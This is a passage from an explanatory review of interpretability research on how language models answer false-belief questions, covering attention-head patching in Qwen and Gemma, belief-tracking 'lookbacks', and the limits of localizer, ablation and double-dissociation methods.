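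The success of the design is also no evidence that models separate social from logical reasoning on their own, because the division in the mixture of experts came from GPT-4o's labels. The model matched or outperformed comparable models without the division, so separating the abilities need not make a model worse. But an ordinary model might perform equally well with them intermixed.

We can learn more about ordinary models from Topo-Omni because the researchers also trained a twin on the same videos without rewarding neighbouring units for responding alike. The twin had about as many selective units, and they were about as selective, but they were scattered instead of clustered. The weak response to belief stories was therefore probably already present in the Qwen model, and clustering the units did not make it stronger.

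As a similar control for the mixture of experts, the researchers trained a version that also has four experts and a router, but without labels that would give the experts different roles. They used it mainly to compare performance. If its router had learned to send questions about beliefs to one expert and questions about photographs to another, that would be evidence of a separation that nobody had imposed.

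## What models compute alike for beliefs, photographs and code

Unlike Han and colleagues, Idil Karen Sahin, Taylor Webb and Steven Frankland compared beliefs with photographs in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. They also added a third task about copied variables in Python code. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the model they studied most closely, many of the same attention heads affected the answer in all three tasks.

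### A food truck, a photograph and a copied list

In one of the false-belief stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on until she can't see it any more. Bob, the owner, then moves the truck to Juniper Lane, where it stays. The model has to say where Alice would go to find the truck. The right answer is Elm Avenue, because she didn't see the move. In the true-belief version, Alice sees Bob move the truck before she drives away, so the answer is Juniper Lane.

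Instead of Alice, the photograph versions have a photographer who takes a picture of the truck before or after Bob moves it. The model has to say where the truck is in the picture. One of the other two story templates is about a woman who dyes her hair, and the other is about a library book that a librarian puts back in a different section. In those, the character can learn of the change from a phone call or a conversation.

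In the Python version, a few lines of code store a list under the name `a`. If the next line is `b = a.copy()`, `b` is a separate list and keeps its old contents when the program later changes `a`. If the next line is `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so the change shows up in `b` too. The model then has to give one of the values in `b`.

Comparing the two versions of Alice's story would mix up two things, since both her knowledge and the right answer change. The researchers separated them by also swapping the streets:

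| Story | Truck starts on | Bob moves it to | Alice sees the move | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Elm Avenue | Juniper Lane | No | Elm Avenue |
| B | Juniper Lane | Elm Avenue | Yes | Elm Avenue |
| C | Juniper Lane | Elm Avenue | No | Juniper Lane |
| D | Elm Avenue | Juniper Lane | Yes | Juniper Lane |

Stories A and B have the same answer, but Alice's belief is false in A and true in B. Her belief is also false in story C, but the answer differs from A's. In story D, her belief is true and the answer differs from A's. The photograph and code prompts follow the same scheme.

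### Scoring one attention head at a time

Sahin and colleagues took their measure from Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, who had used it to study how a model continues abstract patterns. The researchers patch one head at a time, replacing its output at the last token, just before the answer, with its output there on the paired prompt. The head's score is

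$$s = \left(f^{*}[c] - f^{*}[y]\right) - \left(f[c] - f[y]\right)$$

where $f[\cdot]$ is the score, or logit, that the unaltered model gives to a possible next token, and $f^{*}[\cdot]$ is the logit after patching. The right answer is $y$, and $c$ is the answer we would expect if the head carries the property under test. Each extra logit in favour of an answer multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

Suppose the researchers patch a head's output from story A into story B. Both stories have the answer Elm Avenue, so a head that carried only the words "Elm Avenue" would change nothing. A head that carried the information that Alice's belief is out of date should push the model towards Juniper Lane, the truck's old location in story B. Say the unpatched model gives Juniper Lane a logit of 10 and Elm Avenue 16, and the patched model gives them 13 and 15. The score is (13 − 15) − (10 − 16) = 4. The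 model still answers Elm Avenue, but the margin falls from 6 to 2.

### Divergence heads and retrieval heads

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has 1,920 attention heads in 48 layers. In the belief stories, the highest-scoring heads were mostly in layers 29–35 when only divergence changed, and mostly in layers 36–46 when only the answer changed. The researchers conclude that divergence heads in the middle layers register whether a representation is out of date, and that retrieval heads in later layers fetch the answer from the text.

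The 1,920 scores for each condition form a profile. For beliefs, the divergence and answer profiles were only weakly correlated (r = 0.21). When both properties changed at once, the profile closely matched the sum of the other two (r = 0.98), and correlated less with the divergence profile alone (0.81) or the answer profile alone (0.72). The match depended on individual heads, not just on which layers were active. When negative scores were set to zero, the correlation with the sum was 0.97, and shuffling the heads within each layer never produced a correlation above 0.45.

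This means a head has about the same effect whether or not the other property also changes. This result does not show that the retrieval heads use the divergence heads' output, which the researchers tested separately.

The profiles for the three tasks also resembled each other. These correlations use scores with negative values set to zero, but the raw scores give similar correlations.

| Tasks compared | Divergence profiles | Answer profiles |
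|---|---|---|
| Belief and photograph | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Belief and code | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Photograph and code | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The belief profile resembled the code profile more closely than the photograph profile, whereas it should have differed from both if the model had a separate set of divergence heads for beliefs. But only a small fraction of the heads had a reliable effect, so the correlations between profiles mostly reflect a few strong heads, and would barely fall if some weaker heads were used only for beliefs. In the belief stories, 49 heads passed the significance test for divergence, compared with 19 in the photograph stories, where the passing score was higher.

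The retrieval heads are even less tied to beliefs. The researchers included a control story in which the truck moves and the model only has to say where it is. The answer profile for this story correlated at 0.92 with the profile for beliefs and at 0.96 with the profile for photographs. Yang and colleagues had found retrieval heads in Llama-3-70B using a task without a story, in which the model completes sequences of arbitrary tokens that follow a pattern such as ABA.

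### Changing a belief answer with a signal from photographs

The same heads could still carry different signals in different tasks. To test this, Sahin and colleagues chose 22 heads with strong effects on divergence in the belief stories, leaving out those with the strongest effects on the answer. For each head, they calculated how its average output differed between outdated and up-to-date photographs. They scaled that difference to the size of the head's difference for beliefs, then added it to the head's output while the model read a belief story. They did the same with differences from code.

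If the signals are interchangeable, the signal taken from photographs should make the model treat a true belief as outdated, or the reverse. The table shows how far each signal moved the model's preference between the two answers, as a percentage of the effect the task's own signal had.

| Prompts | Signal from beliefs | Signal from photographs | Signal from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
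| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

On belief prompts, the photograph signal worked slightly better than the belief signal (23.2 logits against 20.9, after subtracting the effect of random changes of the same size). The signals had almost no effect when swapped between heads, so they work only when each head gets its own.

This is the strongest evidence that the model treats an outdated belief much like an outdated photograph. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, and signals from stories had less than 40% of the normal effect on code, so the tasks share only some of the model's computation. The comparison may slightly understate how much they share, because the researchers tested each task's own signal on the same prompts they had used to calculate it.

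### Is the signal about divergence or about position?

In all the stories, an outdated belief or photograph points to the first location mentioned, and an up-to-date one points to the second. Swapping the streets doesn't change this. The "divergence" heads might therefore only make the model choose the location mentioned first.

To separate the two possibilities, the researchers wrote 144 programs that varied where the queried item was in the list and how much irrelevant text came before and after it. For each pair of programs, they measured how different the outputs of the divergence heads were. The differences correlated strongly with whether `b` was a copy (r = 0.85) and much less with position (r = 0.10 to 0.21). In another experiment, patching the heads still had 89–99% of its usual effect when the token that supplied the answer was at the same place in both programs.

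Even in those programs, a copy's answer is the earlier of two values. A further experiment helps with this problem by asking about unchanged list items, so the old value was correct for both copies and shared lists. The heads' outputs still differed between the two.

However, this result also makes "divergence" a less certain description, because the outputs did not reliably show whether the queried item had changed. The heads may respond to `b` being a separate list, whether or not the queried value is out of date. The equivalent for Alice would be a signal that she has her own record of where the truck is, even if the truck never moves. A story in which she drives off and nothing happens would test this. The heads' outputs also correlated more strongly with the position of the queried item (0.41 for heads chosen with code) than with copying (0.29), so this experiment does not entirely rule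 out position as part of the signal.

### From the divergence signal to the answer

Sahin and colleagues next asked whether the signal affects which part of the story the retrieval heads attend to. They calculated the average difference between false-belief and true-belief prompts in the vector leaving layer 41, then subtracted four times that difference while the model read false-belief stories. Before the subtraction, for example, 26 retrieval heads in the following layers directed 11.5% of their attention to the truck's old location and 3.5% to its current one. After it, they attended more to the current location. Adding the difference to true-belief prompts had the opposite effect.

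The effect on the model's answers was less clear. On false-belief prompts, accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 94.2%, about the same as after adding a random vector of equal size (94.7%), even though the preference between the two answers had moved by 13.5 logits on average. On true-belief prompts, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 64.4%, while a random vector lowered it only to 85.8%. The change also lowered the average probability of the right answer from 0.90 to 0.63 on simple location questions that involved no beliefs.

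The researchers also tested the queries, the vectors that determine which tokens an attention head attends to. Restoring the retrieval heads' original queries undid 21% of the shift in preference on false-belief prompts and 58% on true-belief prompts, compared with 5% and 7% for other heads in the same layers. The signal therefore works partly by changing where the retrieval heads attend. The researchers consider this evidence only suggestive, because each story has just two candidate locations. With three or more, it would be easier to tell a signal that picks out one location from a bias towards old or new information.

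### What was repeated in a second model

The researchers repeated part of the study in Google's Gemma-2-27B-it. They patched its heads in belief stories under all three conditions, and in photograph stories when only divergence changed. Many of the same heads again responded to divergence for both beliefs and photographs, the retrieval heads were again in later layers, and the effects were again additive (r = 0.99). Gemma's divergence heads, chosen using the stories, also produced different outputs for copied and shared lists.

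In Gemma, the researchers did not patch heads on the code prompts, transfer signals between tasks or redirect retrieval heads. The evidence that a signal from photographs can change an answer about beliefs therefore comes from only one model.

### How a model links Bob, a bottle and beer

In a story with several characters and objects, a model also has to keep track of which belief belongs to whom. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how Llama-3-70B-Instruct does this. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. It does so in four steps:

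1. It labels each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are first, while Carla, the cup and coffee are second. The researchers call these labels ordering IDs.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for Carla and the cup beside the label for the drink. This links the character, the object and its contents. It does the same for Bob, the bottle and "beer".
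3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their labels reach the last token. Attention heads match them to the labels stored at "coffee" and bring back the label "second drink".
4. Attention heads in later layers use "second drink" to find the word itself, and the model answers "coffee".

The researchers call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. In each, the model has put one copy of a label beside some information and another copy where it will use that information. An attention head matches the two copies and brings the information to the place where the model will use it.

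The best evidence for the labels comes from patching. The researchers used another story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the right answer is the first drink. They copied the last token's vector from this story into the original one. When they copied it from layer 56 onwards, the model answered "tea", so the vector already contained the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is the wrong answer to both questions but is the first drink in the original story. At that stage the vector must have carried something like "first drink" rather than the name of a drink.

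The model needs a further step when one character can see another. Bob does not know what is in Carla's cup, so the right answer about his belief is "unknown". If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the answer becomes "coffee". The model labels the added sentence and uses this label to bring information about Carla into its answer about Bob. Prakash and colleagues think this information is Carla's ordering ID, but could not establish this with only two characters.

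They found the same steps in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the model that Sahin and colleagues used. They also found preliminary evidence in the more natural stories of BigToM, though the model stored the information in different parts of its vectors for those stories. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) proposes that, besides using ordering IDs, models can find linked information by matching the word in the question or by following a pointer to the answer word itself.

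These stories do not show whether models use lookbacks only for beliefs. Bob sometimes does not know what is in the cup, but he never holds a false belief about it, and the researchers did not test a version with photographs. A model could use lookbacks to answer any question that requires it to remember which things go together.

### How the two accounts fit together

Sahin and colleagues suggest that lookbacks and divergence heads are parts of one process. The divergence signal would determine whether the stored value or the current one is relevant, and a lookback would then retrieve it. In Alice's story, the signal would indicate that her old information applies, and the retrieval heads would retrieve "Elm Avenue". This is a hypothesis, since nobody has traced both parts in the same experiment.

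*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reports similar evidence from models that read sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The researchers looked for a small part of the model's activity that changed the answer when swapped between prompts. At the word for the colour, the part that controlled answers about Anna's belief also controlled answers about reality, with 89–95% of its usual effect. But at the question, different parts selected Anna's colour and the real one. Removing the part that selects Anna's colour lowered OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

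So these models store believed and real colours in much the same way, but distinguish between them when retrieving one. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Steele and colleagues tested whether the part of the model that makes this selection is used only for beliefs. They found a part that controlled the answer for one kind of context, such as a hypothetical situation, and tested it unchanged on beliefs, past events and paintings. On a scale from 0 for a random part to 1 for full control, the average effect was between 0.71 and 0.89 in three models with about 3 billion parameters. Beliefs were no more separate from the other contexts than those contexts were from each other. Parts found with paintings worked less well for other contexts, so the sharing was incomplete here too.

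Most of these prompts state what Anna believes, so they show how a model uses a stated belief. They provide little evidence of how it would work out what a character such as Alice believes.

### Where belief-specific parts could still exist

If models compute anything specific to beliefs, they most likely do so when working out what Alice knows. Sahin and colleagues patched heads only at the last token, and by then the model may already have established that Alice missed the move. In Llama-3-70B, Prakash and colleagues found information about who can see whom at earlier tokens and in earlier layers. With a photograph, the model instead has to compare when the picture was taken with when the truck moved, and with code it has to recognise `.copy()`. These three steps have little in common, even if they all produce the same signal.

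The study also examined only attention heads, so it doesn't conflict with Han and colleagues' evidence that some feed-forward neurons are specific to social tasks. *Mechanist* (2026) reports "belief heads" in Pythia and OLMo models. These heads matter for questions about beliefs and develop during training alongside the ability to answer them. A head can meet that description and still serve other purposes. The divergence heads in Qwen would have looked like belief heads if tested only on beliefs.

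The order in which models learn abilities gives some indirect evidence about which ones they need first. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested copies of models saved at different points in training. The models generally learned to report the facts of a scene, such as where an object ended up, before they could answer false-belief questions, and they remained better at reporting facts. We would expect this if belief reasoning uses general machinery for tracking a situation, but a model could also build specialised parts on top of that machinery later.

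Another limit is that Sahin and colleagues used only three story templates, each with a single change that a character might miss. None covers wishes, intentions, or what one person thinks another believes. The researchers note that models which solve simple stories can fail on more complicated ones. GPT-4o, an older model, had only 9% accuracy on stories that another team had generated to be difficult. Nobody has tested whether the divergence heads affect answers to stories like those. Sahin and colleagues say they have not ruled out circuits specific to beliefs.

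### What the localizer subtracts

These results suggest a reason why the photograph contrast has had so little success in language models, but no study has yet checked it by running the localizer and the patching experiment on the same model.

The control stories are not supposed to require the ability under test, as Tsvilodub and colleagues note, but in Qwen the photograph stories seem to require much of what the model uses to answer false-belief questions. Suppose a unit's average activity during belief stories is $g + b$, where $g$ is the activity it shows for anything out of date and $b$ is whatever else belief stories add. During photograph stories it is $g + p$. The localizer ranks units by the difference:

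$$(g + b) - (g + p) = b - p$$

The shared part, $g$, cancels out. If a unit carries the divergence signal and has a value of 0.8 in both sets of stories, its difference is zero, and the localizer will not select it even if the model can't answer false-belief questions without it. The localizer could also rank a unit near the top that responds only to people's names and has no effect on the answers.

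This would help explain why removing the selected units often did little more harm than removing random ones, and why AlKhamissi and colleagues found a weak response in Topo-Omni. Both results have other possible explanations.

The cancellation is probably incomplete. The divergence profiles for beliefs and photographs correlated at 0.76, which leaves room for differences. The units that remain after subtraction could include some that help the model work out what Alice saw, and removing those would harm that ability. The localizer studies measured whole blocks, while Sahin and colleagues patched single heads. Many of the models in the removal experiments that used the original stories had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and they may not use the same mechanism as Qwen2.5-14B.

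Adding true beliefs and up-to-date photographs to the localizer would avoid the problem. Researchers could then compare false beliefs with true ones, and separately compare outdated photographs with current ones. Units that respond in both comparisons would be candidates for the shared signal. Units that respond much more strongly in the belief comparison would be candidates for something specific to beliefs:

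$$(\text{false belief} - \text{true belief}) - (\text{outdated photograph} - \text{current photograph})$$

The next step would be to remove each group of units and test the model on questions about beliefs and photographs. If cancellation is the explanation, removing the shared units should lower both scores, while removing the units the original localizer selects should make little difference to either.

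## What selectivity and ablation can show about social reasoning

If removing selective units lowers a model's false-belief scores, researchers still need to meet several conditions before concluding that the model has parts for social reasoning. The units must respond to beliefs and not to something that accompanies them. The model must need those units for social reasoning and for little else. The test questions must also measure theory of mind.

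### Do the units respond to beliefs?

A unit may respond to the words in belief stories rather than to the beliefs. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that one word used in two senses, such as "bank" for money and "bank" of a river, activated more similar sets of neurons in a model than two different words with the same meaning did.

But GPT-2 also had neurons that responded to one sense of a word and not the other, so neurons do not respond only to wording. The intact model picked the right sense 73% of the time. Removing these neurons lowered that by 8 points, while removing neurons that ignored the sense lowered it by less than one point. The researchers could find such neurons because they kept the word the same and changed its meaning. In the belief and photograph stories, the wording and the subject change together. Jamali and colleagues made a fairer comparison by measuring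 units over a question that was identical in both stories of a pair.

Even a unit that does respond to beliefs may respond to other things as well. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty when they see activity in a brain region and infer what the person was thinking about, a step they call reverse inference. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, used Bayes' theorem to work out how much such an inference is worth:

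$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid B)\,P(B)}{P(A \mid B)\,P(B) + P(A \mid \text{not } B)\,P(\text{not } B)}$$

Here $A$ means that the region is active, $B$ means that the person is using the mental process in question, and $P(B)$ is how likely we thought $B$ was before seeing the activity.

Poldrack applied the formula to part of Broca's area, a left frontal region long associated with language, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The region was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8.5%). If we start with a 50% probability that a comparison involves language, activity there raises it only to 69%. The activity is 2.3 times as likely with language as without it, which statisticians conventionally regard as weak evidence.

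The same calculation shows why the choice of control stories matters. Suppose a unit is highly active in 80% of false-belief stories, 10% of photograph stories and 60% of plain descriptions of people. The photograph localizer compares only belief stories with photograph stories. If a text is equally likely to be either, high activity makes a belief story 89% likely. If the text is equally likely to be a belief story or a description of a person, high activity makes a belief story only 57% likely.

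Poldrack suggests two ways to strengthen the inference. One is to use smaller regions. In the Broca's area example, a cube 4 mm wide gave evidence of strength 4.5, while a 40 mm cube gave only 1.7. Han and colleagues similarly found that smaller selections of neurons in models were more specific to one domain. The other is to choose a task that probably engages the process, and to check this with behaviour. A selective unit in a model that can't answer false-belief questions is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind, because we had little reason to expect it there.

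Henson (2006) describes a complementary method, in which researchers use qualitatively different patterns of activity to decide between theories. If models reason about beliefs and photographs differently, the two tasks should produce different patterns. Researchers can test this without first deciding what any single unit does.

### The dispute over localizers

Neuroscientists argued in 2006 about whether to use localizers at all. In *A critique of functional localisers*, Karl Friston and colleagues described a localizer as a larger experiment with some of its conditions missing. The full experiment, a factorial design, includes every combination of the features under study. For theory of mind, it might include stories about beliefs and photographs, each either outdated or current. The localizer uses only the outdated ones, so it can't show whether a unit's response to beliefs depends on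 their being outdated.

Saxe and colleagues replied that the extra conditions take scanning time away from the conditions researchers care about. They also warned that a factorial design uses the same data to select a region and to measure its response. Friston and Henson (2006) pointed out in reply that only the effect used for selection has this problem. Researchers who select voxels by comparing beliefs with photographs can still use the same data to test whether those voxels distinguish outdated from current content.

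For language models, Friston's side has the stronger argument. Scanning time is expensive, but researchers can run a few hundred more stories through a model in minutes, so they have little reason to leave conditions out. The warning about selection still applies, and researchers can address it by keeping some stories out of the selection step and testing on those.

The two sides also disagreed about specificity. Friston and Henson argued that examining one region can never show that a response is specific to it, because unexamined regions might respond the same way. Saxe and colleagues agreed that one region is not enough and recommended comparing several regions or combining localizers with a whole-brain analysis. Model researchers already record every unit, but they usually remove only the top 1%. Unless they also report how the other 99% respond, readers can't tell whether the selected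 units stand out or are just the upper end of a response found throughout the model.

Friston and Henson's last objection, probably the most serious one for models, is that a localizer assumes a region prefers the same things in every task. A region that prefers faces to objects in one task may respond differently in another. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units while models read prompts that already contained the correct answer, then tested those units on questions the models had to answer themselves. So the units that respond when a model reads about a mistaken character may not be the ones it uses to work out that the character is mistaken.

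Saxe and colleagues wrote that a name for a brain region is "a tool, not a conclusion". By that standard, units chosen with the belief stories can be called "theory-of-mind units", as long as nobody treats the label as a finding.

### Selective units may not be important

Researchers had a similar argument earlier about image-recognition networks. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) measured how strongly each unit preferred one class of image, such as cats, and then removed units one at a time. In a network that reads handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost uncorrelated with the harm done by removing it (0.095). In a network that classifies small photographs, removing more selective units tended to do less harm (−0.428).

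Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that removing a highly selective unit can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing the overall score. When they removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of place, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms.

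*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports a similar result in GPT-2, on a task where the model names the person who receives something. Some features each responded to a particular name. Removing one of these features reduced the model's preference for the right answer by an average of 0.67 logits when the feature's name was the answer, and made essentially no difference otherwise. Removing 15 at once lowered accuracy only from 100% to 98.4%.

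Theory-of-mind experiments could miss a unit that helps a model work out what a character can see through a window, if it matters for only a few questions in a large benchmark. Reporting the loss in performance separately for each kind of question would reveal the unit's effect.

Removing units has other limitations. If several units do the same essential job, removing one does little harm. Removal also tests only whether a finished network relies on a unit, not whether the network had to develop such units to do well. To try to avoid these limitations, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the training, rewarding image networks for having less selective units. In one network, average selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy. In another, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Increasing selectivity made every network perform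 worse.

The results from these image classifiers show that a network can perform well while spreading information over units that are individually unselective. A language model that reasons well about beliefs might likewise have few belief-selective units for a localizer to find, though results from image classification don't carry over directly to stories about beliefs.

### Is a coordinate a natural part?

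Most localizer studies remove single coordinates of the vector that passes from block to block. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes this vector as the model's main communication channel and says that some components may erase what earlier ones wrote to it. A block need not keep one kind of information in one coordinate.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a model has to store a belief signal $b$ and an unrelated topic signal $p$, and spreads both over two coordinates:

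$$x_1 = b + p, \qquad x_2 = b - p$$

A later block can recover each signal exactly, since $b = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ and $p = (x_1 - x_2)/2$. If a researcher sets $x_1$ to zero, the block instead computes $(b - p)/2$ for the belief and $(p - b)/2$ for the topic. Removing one coordinate damages both signals, so beliefs and topics would appear to share machinery even though the model kept them perfectly separate.

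Researchers can avoid this by removing a combination of coordinates, here $x_1 + x_2$, which takes out the belief and leaves the topic intact. Steele and colleagues used this approach to look for the small part of a model's activity that selects what Anna believes. The right combination is hard to find because there are infinitely many, and a flexible search may find one that affects the answer through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

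### Coordinates that can wreck a model

A few coordinates are very different from the rest. *BERT Busters* (2021) found that disabling a handful of them, which involved fewer than 0.001% of the model's weights, badly damaged BERT's ability to predict words. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen coordinates had almost no effect.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found even more extreme values in newer models. In Llama-2-7B, a typical value is about 0.2, but coordinates 1,415 and 2,533 reach the hundreds or thousands at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Setting four of these values to zero lowered the model's average score on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their averages left the score unchanged. The values are nearly the same for every text, so they carry almost no information about what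 the text says, but later blocks depend on them. Attention heads, for instance, direct much of their attention to the tokens where these values occur.

In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on many more models. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

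| Model | Intact | Extreme values set to zero | Set to their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

The first four models, or close versions of them, also took part in AlKhamissi and colleagues' removal experiment, which set units to zero.

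This could make the random baseline erratic. In Llama-2-7B, the extreme values stay in the same two coordinates from about block 2 to block 30, which makes 58 units, so a random 1% of the model's units has about a 44% chance of including at least one. Sun and colleagues zeroed the values only where they first appear, and zeroing them in a later block may do much less harm. But if Qwen2.5-3B has similar coordinates, they might explain why removing random units hurt it so much more than removing the selected ones.

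Extreme values could also distort the selection when researchers average over tokens. The largest value in Llama-2-7B is about 2,557, at the first token. That value alone adds 21.3 to its coordinate's average over a 120-token prompt and 20.5 over a 125-token prompt, whatever the story is about. If the belief prompts were consistently a little shorter than the photograph prompts, the localizer could rank this coordinate as selective for beliefs. Leaving the first token out of the average would remove most of the problem.

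The last block has unusual coordinates of its own. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) zeroed 38 of them in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, which lowered its next-word prediction accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2%. Zeroing 38 random coordinates instead changed accuracy by at most 0.1%. Zeroing the unusual coordinates in two other models, OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, lowered accuracy by less than half a point. In most of the models they tested, these coordinates favour very common words such as "the".

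In a successful localizer experiment, removing a few chosen units causes a large loss and removing random ones causes almost none. Outliers could produce the same pattern, so researchers need control units that resemble the selected ones in everything except their response to beliefs. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) partly meets this need. It compares removing 2,672 neurons from a small model, Pythia-160M, with removing each of five control sets that have the same number of neurons per layer as the selected set. Also matching the typical size of each unit's activity would prevent a few extreme units from determining the result.

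### Zero, average or borrowed values

Researchers can replace a unit's activity with zero, its average, or its value on another text. These replacements test different things, as two hypothetical units show.

| | Constant unit | Selective unit |
|---|---|---|
| Average on belief stories | 50 | 6 |
| Average on photograph stories | 50 | 4 |
| **Change on a typical belief story if researchers:** | | |
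| set it to zero | −50 | −6 |
| set it to its overall average | 0 | −1 |
| borrow its value from a photograph story | 0 | −2 |

Zeroing changes the constant unit most, although its activation doesn't differ between the stories. The other two replacements leave that unit unchanged and alter only the differences in activation between stories, which the localizer measured.

Replacing a unit's activation with its average can do more harm than setting it to zero, as Morcos and colleagues found in their image networks. Those units can't go below zero and are often exactly zero, so zero is probably a more normal value for them than the average. The choice also matters less for some parts of a model than for others. When Li and Subramani repeated their tests on sets of neurons using averages instead of zeros, the sets were about as necessary and somewhat more specific to their tasks. With one method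 of choosing the neurons, the gap between harm to a set's own task and harm to other tasks grew from 29.4 to 36.1 points.

Borrowed values can also hurt performance by giving the model information that contradicts the text. This partly explains why the losses in Han and colleagues' experiment were larger with borrowed values than with zeros. An effect that appears with all three replacement methods is more convincing than a larger effect that appears with only one.

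### What a double dissociation requires

Suppose that removing belief-selective units costs a model 15 points on belief questions and 3 points on photograph questions. The units might be specific to beliefs, or the belief questions might just be easier to disrupt. To separate these explanations, researchers look for a second set of units whose removal has the opposite effect. Neuropsychologists call the combined pattern a double dissociation. It might look like this, with invented numbers:

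| Units removed | Loss on belief questions | Loss on photograph questions |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-selective | 15 | 3 |
| Photograph-selective | 4 | 12 |

If the belief questions were simply more fragile, removing the second set would also have hurt them more. The size of the dissociation is the difference between the two rows:

$$(15 - 3) - (4 - 12) = 20$$

Han and colleagues saw this kind of pattern between language and physical reasoning. When they disrupted the language neurons, the models made grammatical mistakes but still mostly reasoned correctly. When they disrupted the neurons for physical reasoning, the models reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

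Jamaa and colleagues ran half of the experiment for beliefs and photographs. They removed the units most selective for belief stories and those most selective for photograph stories, then tested the models on beliefs and mathematics. Because they didn't test the models on photographs, they could not have found a double dissociation even if the models had one.

A proper test needs belief and photograph questions that involve the same objects and offer the same two answers. Otherwise a change in the model's preference for certain answers could affect one set of questions more than the other. The intact model should also be about equally accurate on both sets. A drop from 95% to 80% and a drop from 60% to 45% are both 15 points, but the first is about two and a half times as large on the log-odds scale. Comparing drops in percentage points could therefore create an apparent dissociation or hide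 a real one.

As with any localizer, researchers also have to test the units on stories that they did not use to choose them. Even a clear result would not show what distinguishes the two sets of units, because one might handle information about people in general and the other information about documents. Testing both sets on questions about people that don't involve their beliefs, such as who is taller, would help rule that out.

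### Do false-belief questions test theory of mind in models?

Early results were encouraging. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review a 2024 study by Kosinski in which GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-old children do. An assistant who did not know the study's hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks for it, so that models could not have memorised them.

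Tomer Ullman had already shown in 2023 that small changes to a task could undo such success. In a classic task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original version but often still answered that the person believed the transparent bag contained chocolate. It may have learned what usually happens in stories about mislabelled bags without working out what the person could see.

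Keller and Eisenmann also describe a 2025 reply by Pi and colleagues, who found that many of these errors came from poor knowledge of the physical world, not from a failure to represent beliefs. When they told the models that people can see what is in a transparent bag, the models got many of the questions right. This restores some of the evidence that the models have theory of mind, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. If researchers removed units that a model needs to understand transparent plastic, its score on such questions would fall, and they might mistake this for a loss of social reasoning.

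Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open models from five families on 12 scenarios like the Sally story, in which the character either sees the object move or misses it. Each scenario had 16 versions, which varied the order in which the two places appear, so a model could not do well by always choosing the place mentioned first or last. They compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two places at the end of a sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the".

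In 14 of the 41 models, these probabilities reliably depended on whether the character had seen the move. The best model was right 74.5% of the time and the average model 56.4%, while 613 people averaged 82.7%. Each tenfold increase in a model's size added about 8 points.

Models were more likely to choose the object's old location when the sentence described where John "thinks" the book is than when it described where he "looks for" it. People did the same, to about the same degree as the average model. Trott and colleagues suggest that "thinks" hints that the thought may be wrong, and that models can learn this from how people use the word. A unit that responds to "thinks" could therefore affect answers to false-belief questions without carrying any information about what John saw. Removing it might lower the score, and the unit would then pass both the selectivity and removal tests.

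Of the 41 models, 27 showed no reliable sign of taking account of what the character had seen. Trott and colleagues left out closed frontier models and think it plausible that those would do better, so the scores don't show what the best current models can do. They matter more for localizer studies, which have mostly used open models from some of the same families.

If a model correctly answers where the book is in an old photograph but not where John thinks it is, it can distinguish old information from new, so its errors are more likely to involve beliefs. A model that fails both questions may have failed to track the events. Asking the false-photograph and false-belief questions about the same scene, before and after removing units, would show which problem the removal caused.

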